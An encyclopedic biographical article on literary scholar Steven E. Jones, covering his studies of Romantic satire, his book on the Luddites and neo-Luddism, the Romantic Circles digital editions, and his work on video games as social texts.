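# Steven E. Jones: Scholar of Romantic Satire, Luddism and the Digital Humanities

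## Education, university posts and work on Romantic satire

Steven E. Jones is a retired American professor of English. He began as a specialist in satire of the Romantic period (roughly 1789 to 1832), when Wordsworth, Byron, and Percy and Mary Shelley wrote. He later published on video games, the early history of computers in the humanities, and cell towers. Readers outside literary studies are most likely to know him for his mid-career book *Against Technology: From the Luddites to Neo-Luddism* (2006). The Luddites were English textile workers who, from 1811, acted in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd, and broke machines that they saw as a threat to their trade. Jones's book is about how "Luddite" became an ordinary word for anyone who dislikes technology.

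Jones earned a B.A. at the University of Oklahoma in 1980. He then earned an M.A. in 1983, an M.Phil. in 1985 and a Ph.D. in 1988 at Columbia University, according to the profile kept by his last employer, the University of South Florida (USF). USF's official biography, *Steven Jones*, lists 28 years of teaching at Loyola University Chicago, a visiting professorship at the CUNY Graduate Center in New York in 2014-2015, and the DeBartolo Chair in Liberal Arts at USF from 2016 to 2021.

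At Loyola, Jones was founding co-director of a Center for Textual Studies and Digital Humanities. Textual studies is the study of how people produce, alter, transmit and receive texts, and it covers their physical form as well as their words. Digital humanities combines computing and digital media with humanities research and teaching. The field got that name around 2004. Much of it was previously called humanities computing, the use of computers in humanities research, which scholars usually date from 1949.

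Jones edited the *Keats-Shelley Journal* from 1993 to 2004 and was vice president of the Keats-Shelley Association of America from 2004 to 2013. During those years he also helped run the scholarly website Romantic Circles. The association gave him its Distinguished Scholar Award, which honors a whole career and goes to at most two people a year. USF dates the award to 2013, but the association's *Distinguished Scholar Award* page lists him under the 2014 dinner in Chicago.

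### A violent Shelley

Satire was an unusual subject for a Romanticist in the 1980s. Critics had long treated the lyric as the only truly Romantic kind of poem, as the Shelley scholar Michael Scrivener recalled in *Inside and Outside Romanticism* (2004), and they associated satire with the Neoclassical age of Pope and Swift, against which the Romantics had rebelled. On that view, a Romantic satire was a relic or almost a contradiction in terms. Jones's early work on satire was textual. In 1988, the year of his doctorate, he published *Shelley's Fragment of a "Satire upon Satire"*, a complete transcription of the unfinished poem, with commentary.

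Jones made the full argument six years later in *Shelley's Satire* (1994), the first book-length study of the major satires. He argued that they form a countervoice within Shelley's work. Most readers know Shelley as a lyrical and idealistic poet, whom Matthew Arnold called an ineffectual angel, but in the satires he is ironic and worldly, writes about the news, and wants to hurt his targets. He curses, imagines revenge and hands out punishment, and only sometimes covers this with a joke. Jones found the satires deeply ambivalent because Shelley condemned revenge but was trying to coerce people with words.

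The difficulty is clearest in *The Mask of Anarchy*, a ballad Shelley wrote in Italy after cavalry rode into the crowd at a reform meeting at St Peter's Field, Manchester, in August 1819, an attack soon called the Peterloo Massacre. Government ministers ride through the poem as Murder, Fraud and Hypocrisy. A shining "Shape arrayed in mail" appears, Anarchy falls dead, and a voice calls on the people of England to gather again and, if soldiers attack, to let them "slash, and stab, and maim, and hew" without striking back. The advice is nonviolent, but the poem is full of bloodshed. Jones thought that Shelley had built this bloodshed into the images rather than wishing it away or rising above it. He also traced the Shape, which looks like Shelley at his most otherworldly, to the cheap political prints of the day, in which a figure of light often scatters the powerful.

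Some of the best evidence of how other scholars used the book is in *Reading Shelley's Interventionist Poetry, 1819-1820* (2001), in which Scrivener, Gladden and colleagues discussed the political poems and Jones commented in the margin. One contributor, Mark Kipperman, drew on Jones to answer Susan Wolfson, who had doubted that the *Mask* could have any political effect. Wolfson pointed out that the whole poem is a dream from which the poet never visibly wakes, and that the call to the people has no definite speaker, since the words arise only "as if" the Earth had cried out. Kipperman replied that Shelley's politics lay partly in the popular forms he borrowed, including satirical prints. Jones remarked in the margin that "in the age of General Ludd" a diffuse and anonymous voice was a conventional device for hidden radical leaders, so he was already thinking about Ludd as a piece of rhetoric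 five years before *Against Technology*.

That seems right about the missing speaker, but it doesn't address Wolfson's other worry about whether a poem like this changes anything. Leigh Hunt didn't publish the *Mask* until 1832, ten years after Shelley's death, so the crowds of 1819 never had the chance to recognize their prints in it.

Robert Kaufman, in the same volume, built on an observation by Jones. Jones had noticed that Bertolt Brecht translated part of the *Mask*, and that the critic Walter Benjamin quoted Brecht's version of a stanza from *Peter Bell the Third*, Shelley's satire on Wordsworth. Kaufman followed this up and described much more material. Brecht had translated 25 stanzas of the *Mask* and nine of *Peter Bell the Third* in 1938, and he kept borrowing from both in the poems he wrote in exile in Los Angeles. Jones had used Brecht mainly for contrast. Shelley's mixture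 of violence and hope looks very strange next to a hard-headed twentieth-century satirist, and Jones thought readers should feel that strangeness.

Samuel Gladden wrote about *Swellfoot the Tyrant* (1820), Shelley's burlesque of George IV's quarrel with Queen Caroline, which has a chorus of starving pigs. Jones had read it as a transitional work between the confident exhortation of the *Mask* and the dark irony of Shelley's last long poem, *The Triumph of Life*. At the end the queen rides off to hunt down her enemies, and Jones took this to mean that any deeper political change was still far away. Gladden shared Jones's pessimism about the ending but found the play's politics in the queen's sexual transgressions. In his marginal notes, Jones keeps returning to fairs, carnival and Punch.

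Borushko's emphasis in *Aesthetics of Nonviolence* is almost the opposite of Jones's. He reads the poems after Peterloo as art that refuses coercion through its form. In the sonnet "England in 1819", for example, Shelley lists the king, the princes, the starving people and the army, and declines to make the people the turning point that a reader of sonnets expects. This is persuasive as a point about form, but Shelley also opens the sonnet by calling the king old, mad, blind and despised, and a few lines later describes the rulers as leeches that drop off "blind in blood". Jones's account explains this invective better.

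### How satire and Romanticism defined each other

Jones's first book treated satire as a second voice within one poet. *Satire and Romanticism* (2000) argues that the satiric and the Romantic defined each other throughout the period. Readers around 1800 met satire everywhere, and critics used it to police taste. Poets who offered something new, such as Wordsworth's rustics or Coleridge's supernatural ballads, could expect satirists to attack them, and they shaped their work and public statements accordingly. They presented themselves as sincere and inward, in contrast to the sneering, topical satirists. Over the nineteenth century, critics turned those responses into a description of the age. "Romantic" came to mean sentimental, sincere, sublime and imaginative, roughly the opposite of satiric. Critics left the satirists out of their accounts or treated them as minor figures. Jones ends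 the book with one of these, Ebenezer Elliott, who wrote against the Corn Laws (duties on imported grain) and whom critics remembered as a minor Romantic after they lost interest in his satire.

Coleridge's *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner* is a good test, because few poems look more purely Romantic. A sailor shoots an albatross, his shipmates die under a curse, and he must go on telling the tale to strangers. Jones starts with the poem's literary context. In March 1796 the *Monthly Magazine* printed an English version of Gottfried Bürger's "Lenore", a German ballad in which a dead soldier comes back for his lover, and it fed a craze for ghost ballads. Coleridge reviewed Gothic novels, and in March 1797 he told a friend that he was almost weary of dungeons and old castles. Within months he was writing a horror ballad of his own. In the November 1797 letter where he first mentions the finished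 *Mariner*, he also says he has sent off three sonnets, signed Nehemiah Higginbottom, that mock the sentimental style he shared with his friends.

Coleridge later cut the passage in the 1798 *Mariner* where the dead sailors raise their right arms, which burn like torches. For the 1817 edition he added marginal notes in the voice of a scholar from an earlier age who calmly explains each horror. In the *Biographia Literaria* of the same year, he reprinted the Higginbottom sonnets to prove that he had been the first to laugh at his own youthful faults. He was disowning the poem's kinship with the popular ghost ballad, with its shudders and easy tears. The revised *Mariner* could pass for a philosophical and symbolic poem, and later critics made that version a model of what "Romantic" means.

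David Macbeth Moir's 1819 parody, "The Rime of the Auncient Waggonere", undercut the dignity of Coleridge's revised "Ancient Mariner". Moir's waggoner stops a tailor on the way to a wedding, and where Coleridge's guest hears the bridal music, the tailor smells the cabbage pot. The albatross becomes a grey goose, which the waggoner knocks down with the butt of his whip and a companion roasts. The waggoner also knocks down a bailiff. Moir adds mock-learned marginal notes, including a solemn one about the cabbage whetting the tailor's appetite, and closes with a moral about avoiding bad company. The jokes work because Coleridge's own marginal notes were already comically flat beside the verse, and because his story, without the metaphysics, is about a rough stranger who detains people and once killed a bird for no reason. Moir exposes the old horror ballad under the revision. In 1989 the cartoonist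 Hunt Emerson did so more literally by drawing the burning-armed corpses that Coleridge had cut and making them the frontispiece of his comic-book *Mariner*.

Coleridge understood that parody could also help a poet. He once observed that people read parodies of new poems as satires and parodies of old ones as compliments, and by mocking himself first he received some of the compliment early. It is unclear how much of this was strategy. The letter of November 1797 is decent evidence that he was ambivalent about the fashionable style while he was still using it. The idea that he revised in 1817 with his place in literary history in mind is an inference from the pattern, and Jones concedes that it is difficult to separate the intended ironies of the marginal notes from the accidental ones. But the argument doesn't depend on Coleridge's intention, because the revision moved the poem away from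 the popular ballad whatever he had in mind.

One reviewer thought it hard to overestimate the importance of this new picture of the period, and praised Jones for restoring neglected writers such as Elliott and the radical journalist Thomas Wooler. The same reviewer criticized the book's treatment of women. Because Jones traces how "Romanticism" was constructed, he writes mostly about the men the label came to cover. Women appear mainly as groups, such as bluestocking hostesses, and Felicia Hemans, one of the most widely read poets of the time, appears only briefly. The reviewer also expected some readers to find Jones's use of "genre" and "mode" slippery.

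A third, more fundamental complaint from that review is that satire may have been only one part of a larger popular literature, and that Wordsworth and Coleridge may have been defining themselves against popularity itself. Francis Jeffrey, a leading critic of the day, valued the poet George Crabbe for the pleasure he gave the general public, and Wordsworth answered that poets must create the taste by which readers judge them. The *Mariner* fits this explanation at least as well as it fits Jones's, because Coleridge was using satire to back away from a popular ballad.

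### *The Satiric Eye*

Jones next edited *The Satiric Eye* (2003), whose eleven essays look well beyond the famous poets. Marilyn Gaull wrote on the pantomimes that thousands of Londoners watched every night, Donelle Ruwe on children's chapbooks, and John Strachan on the comic advertisements of a New York barber. Stuart Curran's essay on Jane Taylor, in his view the only woman among the Romantic poets to specialize in satire, fills a little of the gap the reviewer had found in the earlier book.

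Some of the essays bear directly on Jones's claim about mutual definition. Nicola Trott argued that Wordsworth's poems already contained the parodies that hostile critics made of them, so that the new poetry and the new criticism belonged to one system. This is Jones's thesis applied to Wordsworth instead of Coleridge. Michael Gamer's essay fits the thesis less well. It showed that William Gifford had commercial reasons, as well as the apparent ones of taste, for attacking the Della Cruscans, a fashionable school of sentimental poets. Their publisher, John Bell, was undercutting the London book trade with cheap reprints. Marcus Wood's essay on satire and slavery gives reason to doubt that satirists were naturally on the side of reform. He found images from a pro-slavery satire of 1793 reappearing in a Wordsworth poem of 1820.

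Scrivener judged the essays uniformly good. He missed only an essay on Blake, and he thought its absence was accidental. He wrote that Romantic satire had been a subject for "maybe an article" before 1980 and was now a field. Scrivener had a connection to Jones, having edited the 2001 volume that included Jones's notes, but he did not give Jones sole credit. He thought Gary Dyer's bibliography had settled how much satire the period produced, and that nobody could treat such satire as an anomaly afterward. Jones returned to the subject in *Politics and Satire* (2013), a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of Percy Bysshe Shelley* that sets the *Mask* and *Peter Bell the Third* beside Shelley's prose pamphlets on reform.

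## Against Technology: how the Luddites came to stand for a philosophy

In *Against Technology*, Jones (2006) wrote a history of Luddism as an idea rather than a history of the riots. He describes himself as "an English professor, not a historian" and refers readers who want the facts to E. P. Thompson, Eric Hobsbawm and other social historians. The project grew out of hearing some of his students in Chicago, usually environmental activists, call themselves Luddites though they carried the same laptops and phones as everyone else. He began asking people on campus and at parties who the Luddites had been. A few guessed an obscure religious sect, and many were confident that a Luddite is anyone who hates technology. When he told them about Yorkshire workers who took sledgehammers to cloth-finishing machines, they eagerly agreed with the Luddites' "philosophy", although he had been careful not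 to mention one. They meant that they felt too dependent on their cars or were furious with their computers.

The book is an attempt to explain that leap from a secret, collective movement to a private conviction.

### A trade and its invented general

The Luddites were skilled workers who objected to particular machines and to the owners who ran them. In Nottinghamshire, where the raids began, stocking-knitters objected to wide frames, which made large sheets of cloth to be cut up into cheap stockings. They also objected to "colting", the hiring of untrained people to do the new work. In Yorkshire, the croppers, who trimmed the nap of finished cloth with huge hand shears, were losing work to machines that did the same job. Jones calls the Luddites technologists because they all worked every day with equipment that was hard to use.

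A threatening letter of February 1812, addressed from "Robin Hoods Cave" in Sherwood Forest, shows how narrow a Luddite complaint could be. The writer orders a manufacturer to stop making two articles, "Single Press & 2 Course Warp", but says nothing about machines in general. He threatens to burn down the manufacturer's house if the order is ignored, and gives a recipe for the mixture of turpentine, tar and gunpowder he would use.

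According to a pamphlet of 1813, the Luddites' invented general began as Ned Ludd, a dim and irritable stocking-weaver near Nottingham who once smashed his frame in a temper. Weavers who were fed up would say, "I have a good mind to Ned Ludd it." By late 1811 he had become a general, and sometimes a king. Jones, who had spent years on satire as a form of attack, thinks the promotion was a joke at the masters' expense. In April 1812 guards at a cotton factory in Middleton, near Manchester, fired on a crowd, and the next day more than a hundred armed men marched in behind a straw dummy of General Ludd. A Huddersfield magistrate received a letter from Ludd's "Solicitor", writing from "Ludds Court at Nottingham". In the ballad "General Ludd's Triumph" the trade tries the offending frames and condemns them to death. Jones hears mockery with a threat behind it in all this, where some novelists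 and historians had seen a clumsy imitation of the real courts. He compares it to a case that the historian Robert Darnton described, in which print-shop workers in eighteenth-century Paris put their master's cats on trial, hanged them and laughed about it for days.

The straw general and the mock solicitor support this reading well. The cats are weaker evidence, since they come from another country and a much earlier generation. The sources are also a difficulty, because nearly everything known about the Luddites comes from newspapers, magistrates, spies and trial records. "General Ludd's Triumph" survives in the government's own files, so it clearly dates from the Luddites' time. The origin of the "Croppers' Song", the best-known Yorkshire ballad, is less certain. Frank Peel, a Victorian local historian, attributed it to a cropper who sang it in a pub in February 1812, and Jones himself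 describes Peel's history as "novelized". Some of the myth that Jones credits to the Luddites may therefore be the work of later generations.

### From machinery to technology

The Luddites and their contemporaries spoke of "machinery", and the Victorians debated "the machinery question". In Jones's account, the habit of talking about technology as a single force that wants things, bites back or takes over dates from the mid-twentieth century, and especially from the years after Hiroshima. The vocabulary alone is weak evidence that the Luddites had no such idea, because people can have an idea before they have a word for it. The threatening letters are better evidence, because their writers could have denounced machines as such but instead named the goods and wages they objected to.

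By the 1990s the meaning of "Luddite" had changed a lot. In 1998 Microsoft's lead lawyer described the US government's antitrust case against the company as "a return of the Luddites". After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the technology booster George Gilder wrote of "Osama Bin Luddites". Jones observes that the enthusiasts and the neo-Luddites of this period both thought of technology as autonomous and more or less unstoppable, though they disagreed about whether that was good. Jones rejects this premise. He thinks of technology as "always a human system", with owners and programmers as well as users, and he would rather argue about specific technologies than be for or against all of them.

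Jones traces the love of nature in neo-Luddism to Romantic poetry, or at least to a simplified memory of it. Kirkpatrick Sale, the most influential neo-Luddite writer of the 1990s, and the newspaper columnist William Safire both cited Blake's "dark Satanic Mills" as if he had been speaking for the Luddites. Blake engraved the phrase in 1804, before the Luddites existed. He may have had in mind a steam-powered flour mill near his home in London, which burned down in 1791, or the forges that supplied the war against France. He was also a lifelong Londoner who distrusted raw nature and imagined paradise as a city. Wordsworth fits better, but like Blake he wrote little about the wages of stocking-knitters, and in one sonnet he has nature embrace steamboats and railways as "her lawful offspring".

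Byron, whose estate was in Nottinghamshire, gave his first speech in the House of Lords on February 27, 1812, against a bill to make frame-breaking a hanging offense. Before the speech, he wrote to the Whig leader Lord Holland that one man on the new frames did the work of seven and turned out worse goods, and he joked that Holland would think him "half a frame-breaker". A few days after the speech, he published an anonymous satire on the bill, and the *Nottingham Review* reprinted it on March 6, where Luddites could read it. The bill passed anyway. In 1816 he sent his friend Thomas Moore a song with the line "down with all kings but King Ludd".

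Jones argues that Byron borrowed energy from the Luddites for his own career and gave them the character of the Byronic hero, a noble and brooding outlaw. That description fits the song, with its winding-sheets and gore, but it fits the letter to Holland less well. The letter is about jobs and the quality of stockings, and it comes close to the workers' own case. So at least one Romantic poet passed on the Luddites' grievances fairly accurately, but later readers preferred the outlaw.

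Jones argues that modern neo-Luddism finally emerged from the 1960s counterculture, which was closely split between utopian hopes for technology and apocalyptic fears of it. Someone today may have absorbed a line of Blake, a Wordsworth sonnet, the plot of a novel and a few monster films, and think of the mixture as "the Luddite philosophy". Jones concludes that neo-Luddism descends much more from these representations than from anything the Luddites believed.

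### *Frankenstein* without Luddites

Jones expects most people asked for a Luddite novel to name Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), though it has no Luddites and very little machinery. The novel is a good test of his argument because Shelley began it in 1816, during the last phase of the Luddite raids, among people who took an interest in them.

Percy Shelley liked science. He had turned his rooms at Oxford into a chemistry laboratory, and in 1820 he put money into a friend's steamboat scheme. He also sympathized with the Luddites. In 1812 he cursed the troops on their way to Nottingham if they killed any of its starving inhabitants, and after the execution of fourteen Yorkshire Luddites in 1813, his first wife, Harriet, wrote to his publisher proposing a fund for their children. Evidently he saw no conflict between supporting the machine-breakers and investing in steam. The evidence about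 Percy is strong, but Jones admits that Mary, who was a teenager in 1812, left little direct evidence of what she thought about the Luddites.

The allegory doesn't hold together very well either. Reading the novel as a Luddite parable means treating Victor Frankenstein as an industrialist, his creature as the machinery, and the creature's revenge as the workers' revenge on machinery. The creature can hardly be both the machine and the machine-breaker. Elizabeth Gaskell, who used the story in her factory novel *Mary Barton* (1848), made the monster stand for the workers, whom the educated classes had created and then feared. Victor is also inconsistent about the moral. On his deathbed he warns an explorer against ambition, even in science, and then takes the warning back, saying "yet another may succeed."

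Sale and Safire both rely on one line from the creature, "You are my creator, but I am your master", which they treat as a prophecy of machines out of control. In *Frankenstein*, the creature, who is lonely and wants a mate, says it on a remote Scottish island just after Victor has torn apart the half-finished female companion he had promised to make. Victor resembles a frame-breaker in this scene more than the creature does.

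Jones is interested in how the antitechnology reading of *Frankenstein* took over. He doesn't claim that the novel defends science, and nothing above shows that it does. Nineteenth-century stage versions gave Victor a laboratory with glassware and steam, and Hollywood later added the electrical equipment. By the late 1990s, Greenpeace hardly needed the novel to make its point. It could put a monster mask on the cartoon tiger from a cereal box, add the words "Frankenfood BAD!", and rely on people to understand the message that genetically modified corn was the work of mad scientists.

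### Rawfolds Mill, seen from a distance

The myth of the Luddite attack on Rawfolds Mill is based on a real event. On the night of April 11, 1812, more than a hundred men marched on the mill, near Liversedge in Yorkshire, where the owner, William Cartwright, was waiting inside with armed militiamen. The attackers brought a great sledgehammer called Enoch, after Enoch Taylor, the local blacksmith who made both the hammers and much of the machinery they were used to smash. People said, "Enoch made them, Enoch shall smash them." The attackers failed to break down the mill's doors.

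Jones writes that two men were killed on the spot and at least two more died of their wounds, but elsewhere he mentions only two, both mortally wounded. In the most famous story about the attack, a dying Luddite, usually identified as John Booth, asks his interrogator whether he can keep a secret. When the man says yes, Booth replies, "Aye, so can I," and dies. Jones thinks the story is too good to be true, but he takes it as a fair warning to historians that there are limits to what they will ever learn.

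Charlotte Brontë retold the attack in *Shirley* (1849), in which two middle-class women watch from a distance in the dark and can hardly see what is happening. In a review of *Against Technology*, McKusick (2007) highlights Jones's comment that "the women's perspective mimics the reader's own position in history". The comparison suits the archive, most of which comes from people who watched or feared the Luddites. It fits this scene better than the whole novel, though, since elsewhere Brontë lets an unemployed worker make his case directly to the mill owner.

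Jones also discusses Peel and E. P. Thompson in his chapter on Luddite novels, because he thinks Thompson's social history owes something to Peel, who wrote history rather like a novelist. If he is right, storytelling has shaped the standard history of the Luddites as well as the fiction.

### Sale's case for continuity

Sale's *Rebels Against the Future* (1995) was the book that 1990s activists quoted. Its first part is about the historical Luddites and its second is about the new ones. Sale argued that both had the same enemy, an ideology of technological progress that serves capitalism and has not essentially changed since the eighteenth century. He promoted the book by smashing a personal computer on stage with a sledgehammer. In 1996 he addressed a "Second Luddite Congress" in Ohio, although there had been no first one.

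Sale was less naive than the hammer suggests. He told the congress that General Ludd was the weavers' "mythical creation". In an interview quoted in O'Gorman's *The Making of a Digital Humanities Neo-Luddite* (2017), he said that modern Luddites were not yet taking up the sledgehammer and were relying on "the book and the lecture". So he knew that the methods had changed, and his claim was about purpose.

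Jones replies that the purposes were different too. The Luddites wanted to change wages and working practices in 1812, not rebel against the future, and they appealed to old trade customs because those customs protected them. Jones finds no evidence that they worried about the environment or wanted a simpler life. At a conference in New York in 2001, Sale rewrote the end of the *Communist Manifesto* so that his listeners had nothing to lose but the "boxes" on their desks. He had replaced the chains of Marx's workers with computers that many in his audience could choose to give up. Jones quotes the writer Edward Tenner's summary of the change, from the indignation of nineteenth-century producers to the irritation of twentieth-century consumers.

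But Jones grants Sale a good deal. Some Luddites did see the machines as part of a larger economic system, the new doctrine of free trade, and he accepts that opponents of global free trade have some historical basis for using the name. He also thinks Sale used Ned Ludd much as radicals around Manchester had. They took the name from Nottinghamshire, and weavers, miners and political reformers could unite under it. And he admires the California Croppers, who in 1998 destroyed a plot of genetically engineered corn near Berkeley by playing football on it. They signed their press release "Captain Swing", after the mythical leader of English farm laborers who burned barns and broke threshing machines in the 1830s. The Croppers were not farm laborers and made no wage demands, but Jones thinks they got the tone right.

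These concessions support most of what Sale needed for his politics. Jones's own evidence makes the connection between 1812 and 1995 defensible as far as it concerns who controls an economy and who bears the losses when it changes. Sale's case fails on nature, the simple life and technology as a single enemy.

### Correcting the myth or studying it

Jones says near the start that correcting distortions is "not the primary purpose of this book", though all this sounds like correction. He thinks people will make what they need out of the past, and that a critic can learn more by asking why they do. After several pages on what neo-Luddites get wrong about *Frankenstein*, he says that he has "no desire to correct" them. He was much firmer in an essay for fellow Romanticists that same year, arguing that they have a responsibility to challenge the easy attribution of an antitechnology philosophy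 to the Luddites.

The difference is partly due to audience, since scholars have a duty to the historical record that a gardener who calls herself a Luddite does not. But the firmer statement describes the book better. Jones can't call something a distortion without some idea of what it distorts, and he writes in the introduction that people have "wrongly interpreted" the weavers as champions of nature. His history of the myth works only if he is right about the Luddites. The disclaimer makes sense as a statement of emphasis, or as modesty about how few records survive.

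### Reviews and later use

The literary scholar James McKusick, whose work on Blake is cited in *Against Technology*, called the book "magisterial". He saw that it questions the supposed continuity between the Luddites and the neo-Luddites. Yet he also wrote of beliefs shared by everyone who has resisted "the encroachment of technology into everyday life", which describes the Luddites in neo-Luddite terms.

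D. Travers Scott (2007), a communication scholar, gave the most accurate short summary of the book in a review that also covered two others on technology. Scott wrote that Luddites and neo-Luddites share a radical anticapitalism and a talent for using the media, but differ in class, philosophy, practice and even what they see as the enemy. He thought Jones made the subject somewhat less heated by showing how people had built the myth of demonic technology.

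*Against Technology* runs from Ned Ludd's followers to Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose mail bombs killed three people, but on Jones's account no single movement connects them. He warns repeatedly against treating the Luddite legacy as a simple inheritance. He describes an idea that passed from person to person many times, and Kaczynski picked up a late version of it. Jones does call Kaczynski a "troubling exemplar" of neo-Luddism, and he mentions an activist's notebook with a sticker that read "be like ted, just undo it!" The physicist Robert Park (2007), in a *Physics Today* review also titled *Against Technology*, wrote that Jones "traces the movement" from Ludd's followers to Kaczynski, a summary the book's subtitle invites. Park enjoyed the book and found Jones's approach more interesting than the usual defense of technology by technologists. He opened his review with the urge to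 take a hammer to one's laptop, much like the people Jones had met at parties.

None of the three reviewers was a labor historian, and none of them tested Jones's account of the Luddites against the archives.

Marcel O'Gorman put the book to practical use in a seminar on "Digital Abstinence" at the University of Waterloo in Canada, where he handed his graduate students a sledgehammer and an old computer. They smashed the computer and then worried about its lead and mercury, and some thought it a waste of parts. O'Gorman wanted a neo-Luddite version of the digital humanities, in which scholars build things that question efficiency and commercial innovation. His students also made pinhole cameras and learned to develop the pictures slowly in a darkroom.

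O'Gorman took from Jones the picture of the Luddites as technologists protecting a trade, and applied it to humanities scholars who distrust digital work. He argued that they too are defending a way of life that depends on particular tools and skills, such as close reading. Jones warned against this "just like the Luddites" reasoning, but O'Gorman's example is better than most because it starts from the trade and leaves nature out. O'Gorman is less careful about Jones's own position. He presents Jones as following Sale in rescuing the Luddites' reputation, and so passes over the main quarrel in Jones's book. He also credits Jones with sorting neo-Luddites into green, red and black, for ecologists, leftists and anarchists. In Jones's opening chapter, those are the colors of the antiglobalization movement as a whole, only some of whose members called themselves Luddites.

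## Digital editions and video games studied as texts

In mid-1995, Jones and three other scholars began to build a website called Romantic Circles. The site and Jones's later books on video games share an idea from textual studies, that the meaning of a text depends partly on how people make, circulate and use it.

Textual scholars used to compare the surviving copies of a work to remove copyists' and printers' errors and recover what the author had intended. In the 1980s D. F. McKenzie and Jerome McGann argued that the altered versions deserved study too, because each had its own makers and readers. McKenzie also extended the word "text" to cover maps, music, films and anything stored on a computer. In *Dickens on Lost*, Jones (2007) took up their term "social text", meaning a work considered together with the people and forces that produce and receive it, from its typography to its sales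 and its readers' replies. Scholars can ask who made each version of a website or game and how it reached people, just as an editor does with a poem.

### A broadside on the early web

Jones founded the website Romantic Circles with Neil Fraistat, Donald Reiman and Carl Stahmer. They worked from different cities, coded the pages by hand, and shared files over dial-up connections. Stahmer was the only programmer. The full site went online in 1996 with peer-reviewed editions and scholarship. Its name refers to the social circles in which the Romantics wrote and to the "ten thousand orbs" that spin in Shelley's *Prometheus Unbound*. The second reference was a private joke about the apocalyptic way people talked about the internet at the time.

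Jones edited one of the first two texts, Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), a novel about a plague that wipes out humanity in the twenty-first century. The edition links it to other fiction of the time, including T. H. Lister's sketch of fashionable life in 2130, which has steam-powered porters, robotic hunting machines and automatic letter-writers. Novelists in the 1820s could imagine such gadgets, but Mary Shelley used hardly any. Her characters travel by balloon, but balloons were already old. Jones took this as evidence that technology in the modern sense mattered little to her. A printed edition could have included the same comparison in an appendix, but it would have cost more.

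Reiman and Fraistat edited the other text, Percy Shelley's satire "The Devil's Walk". Shelley modeled it on "The Devil's Thoughts", a popular 1799 newspaper poem by Coleridge and Robert Southey, in which the Devil strolls about England like a gentleman farmer inspecting his livestock. Shelley's first version, in a letter of January 1812, has nine stanzas. He then expanded it to thirty for a broadside, a single printed sheet in the style of a street ballad, and added three stanzas on the Prince Regent and his tight pantaloons. Jones had argued in *Shelley's Satire* that Shelley wanted readers to notice how much he had borrowed.

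That summer Shelley was living on the Devon coast and sending out radical broadsheets by post, by hand, in bottles dropped into the Bristol Channel, and by balloon. On August 19, officials in Barnstaple arrested his servant, Daniel Healey, for putting up another of the sheets, *Declaration of Rights*. The sheets lacked the printer's name required by law. Healey couldn't pay the £200 fine and went to jail for six months. Reiman (1997) writes in *Shelley and Popular Culture* that the authorities also seized many copies of "The Devil's Walk", and that Shelley's party got rid of the rest and fled. The only surviving copy is one the town clerk sent to the Home Secretary.

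Jones concluded that the poem's meaning is inseparable from the way Shelley distributed it. His case is strong. Most of the stanzas Shelley added are plain denunciation, and in a volume of collected poems they look like a weaker version of a funnier original, but circulating them on an anonymous sheet was a crime. Jones has less support for his picture of Shelley setting the type himself with ink on his hands. Reiman and Fraistat had suggested this was possible, and Jones admits that the image is largely imagined.

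The online edition put several versions of "The Devil's Thoughts" beside Shelley's poem, including two of Coleridge's later revisions on one screen. Fraistat (1997) explained in *The "Devil" to Edit* that readers at first had to leave the poem to read a note. The editors then divided the screen into three panels, with the poem in the largest, the notes to its right, and the differences between versions underneath. Fraistat contrasted the "slow time" of printed editions with online editions, which can change overnight and need never be finished. An online edition can also be as small as a single short poem, which a publisher would rarely print as a book.

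But the edition was weakest on the subject that interested Jones. In October 1997 it lacked the official papers sent to the Home Office with the surviving broadside. The editors wanted to add transcriptions if the Public Record Office agreed, and were also waiting for permission to show a photograph of the letter version. Fraistat called the edition a "textual hybrid" because he and Reiman had prepared most of its contents for a printed edition of Shelley. Readers could easily compare the wording of the versions but could not trace the surviving broadside's path from Barnstaple to London.

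The editors also had to choose a markup language, the set of tags that label the parts of a text for a computer. They chose HTML, the simple language of ordinary web pages, and planned a version in SGML (Standard Generalized Markup Language) for later. Scholars preferred SGML, which can label a poem's structure in much more detail, so that readers can run more complex searches and the files stay usable as machines change. But most browsers couldn't read SGML, and the best conversion software Fraistat could find produced plainer pages.

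Jones still defended the choice of HTML in 2006. Readers had been using the texts for a decade, and archives that had started in SGML were having to convert their files anyway, to a newer language called XML. Romantic Circles was by then considering a similar conversion for some of its own texts. The comparison is a little too favorable to HTML, because XML is a simplified form of SGML, and an archive that had already labeled its structure would have had less to add. But HTML made sense for editors who cared about circulation, because people could read poems published in it.

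### The case for engagement

In his 2006 essay for fellow Romanticists, Jones answered colleagues who had smirked and asked him, more than once in the late 1990s, what Romanticists were doing on the internet. He also answered C. P. Snow, the English scientist and novelist who described the sciences and the humanities as "two cultures" and called literary intellectuals "natural Luddites". Jones objected to Snow's history because the Luddites were skilled users of machinery, but most of the essay is about what literary scholars should do.

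Jones pointed out that technology companies were already using Romantic language. They advertised computers with windows onto magical landscapes and slogans about individual genius, such as Apple's "Think Different". They also promised that something even better was always about to arrive. A scholar of Wordsworth and Shelley can recognize this language and explain where it came from. Jones thought scholars would do that better if they also built things with the technology. He cited the theorist Donna Haraway, who had argued that critics of science and technology should take responsibility for both from the inside.

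Jones took the skeptics' fears seriously. He thought many of them were worried about their jobs and about becoming "knowledge workers" whom a university could easily replace. He drew on the literary scholar Alan Liu, who had found the management books of the 1990s, such as *Elizabeth I CEO*, hostile to history except as a source of tips. Jones concluded that cultural historians needed to be involved, because the people running the networks had little interest in the past.

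His example from 2006 was "Poets on Poets," a podcast in which contemporary poets read their favorite Romantic poems aloud. Romantic Circles released a new recording each week, and a class could compare several recordings of the same Keats ode to hear how each reader had interpreted it. The podcast is a good answer to anyone who thinks Romantic poetry and digital media don't mix, but it does less to address the worry about jobs. A graduate student built the podcast's feed, and Jones says little about how universities should pay for such work or credit it. He concedes that the site might one day be accused, as Shelley was over his balloons, of reaching no one who matters.

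### Packaging, publicity and play

In *The Meaning of Video Games* (2008), Jones applied the idea of the social text to a medium few textual scholars had studied. McGann and others had been using gamelike environments, such as *Ivanhoe*, to study how people interpret literature. Jones reasoned that if a social text is like a game, a game is also a social text. Its meaning comes from its rules and its designers' intentions, but also from what players do with it and what surrounds it.

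Jones used the French critic Gérard Genette's term "paratext" for the material surrounding a text. A book's paratext includes its title, cover and preface, as well as interviews with its author. Genette thought of it as a threshold that readers cross on their way into the book. Jones counted a game's packaging, trailers, tie-in novels and fan forums as paratext. He thought that in popular media this material had moved from the edge to the center and become "the essence of the text".

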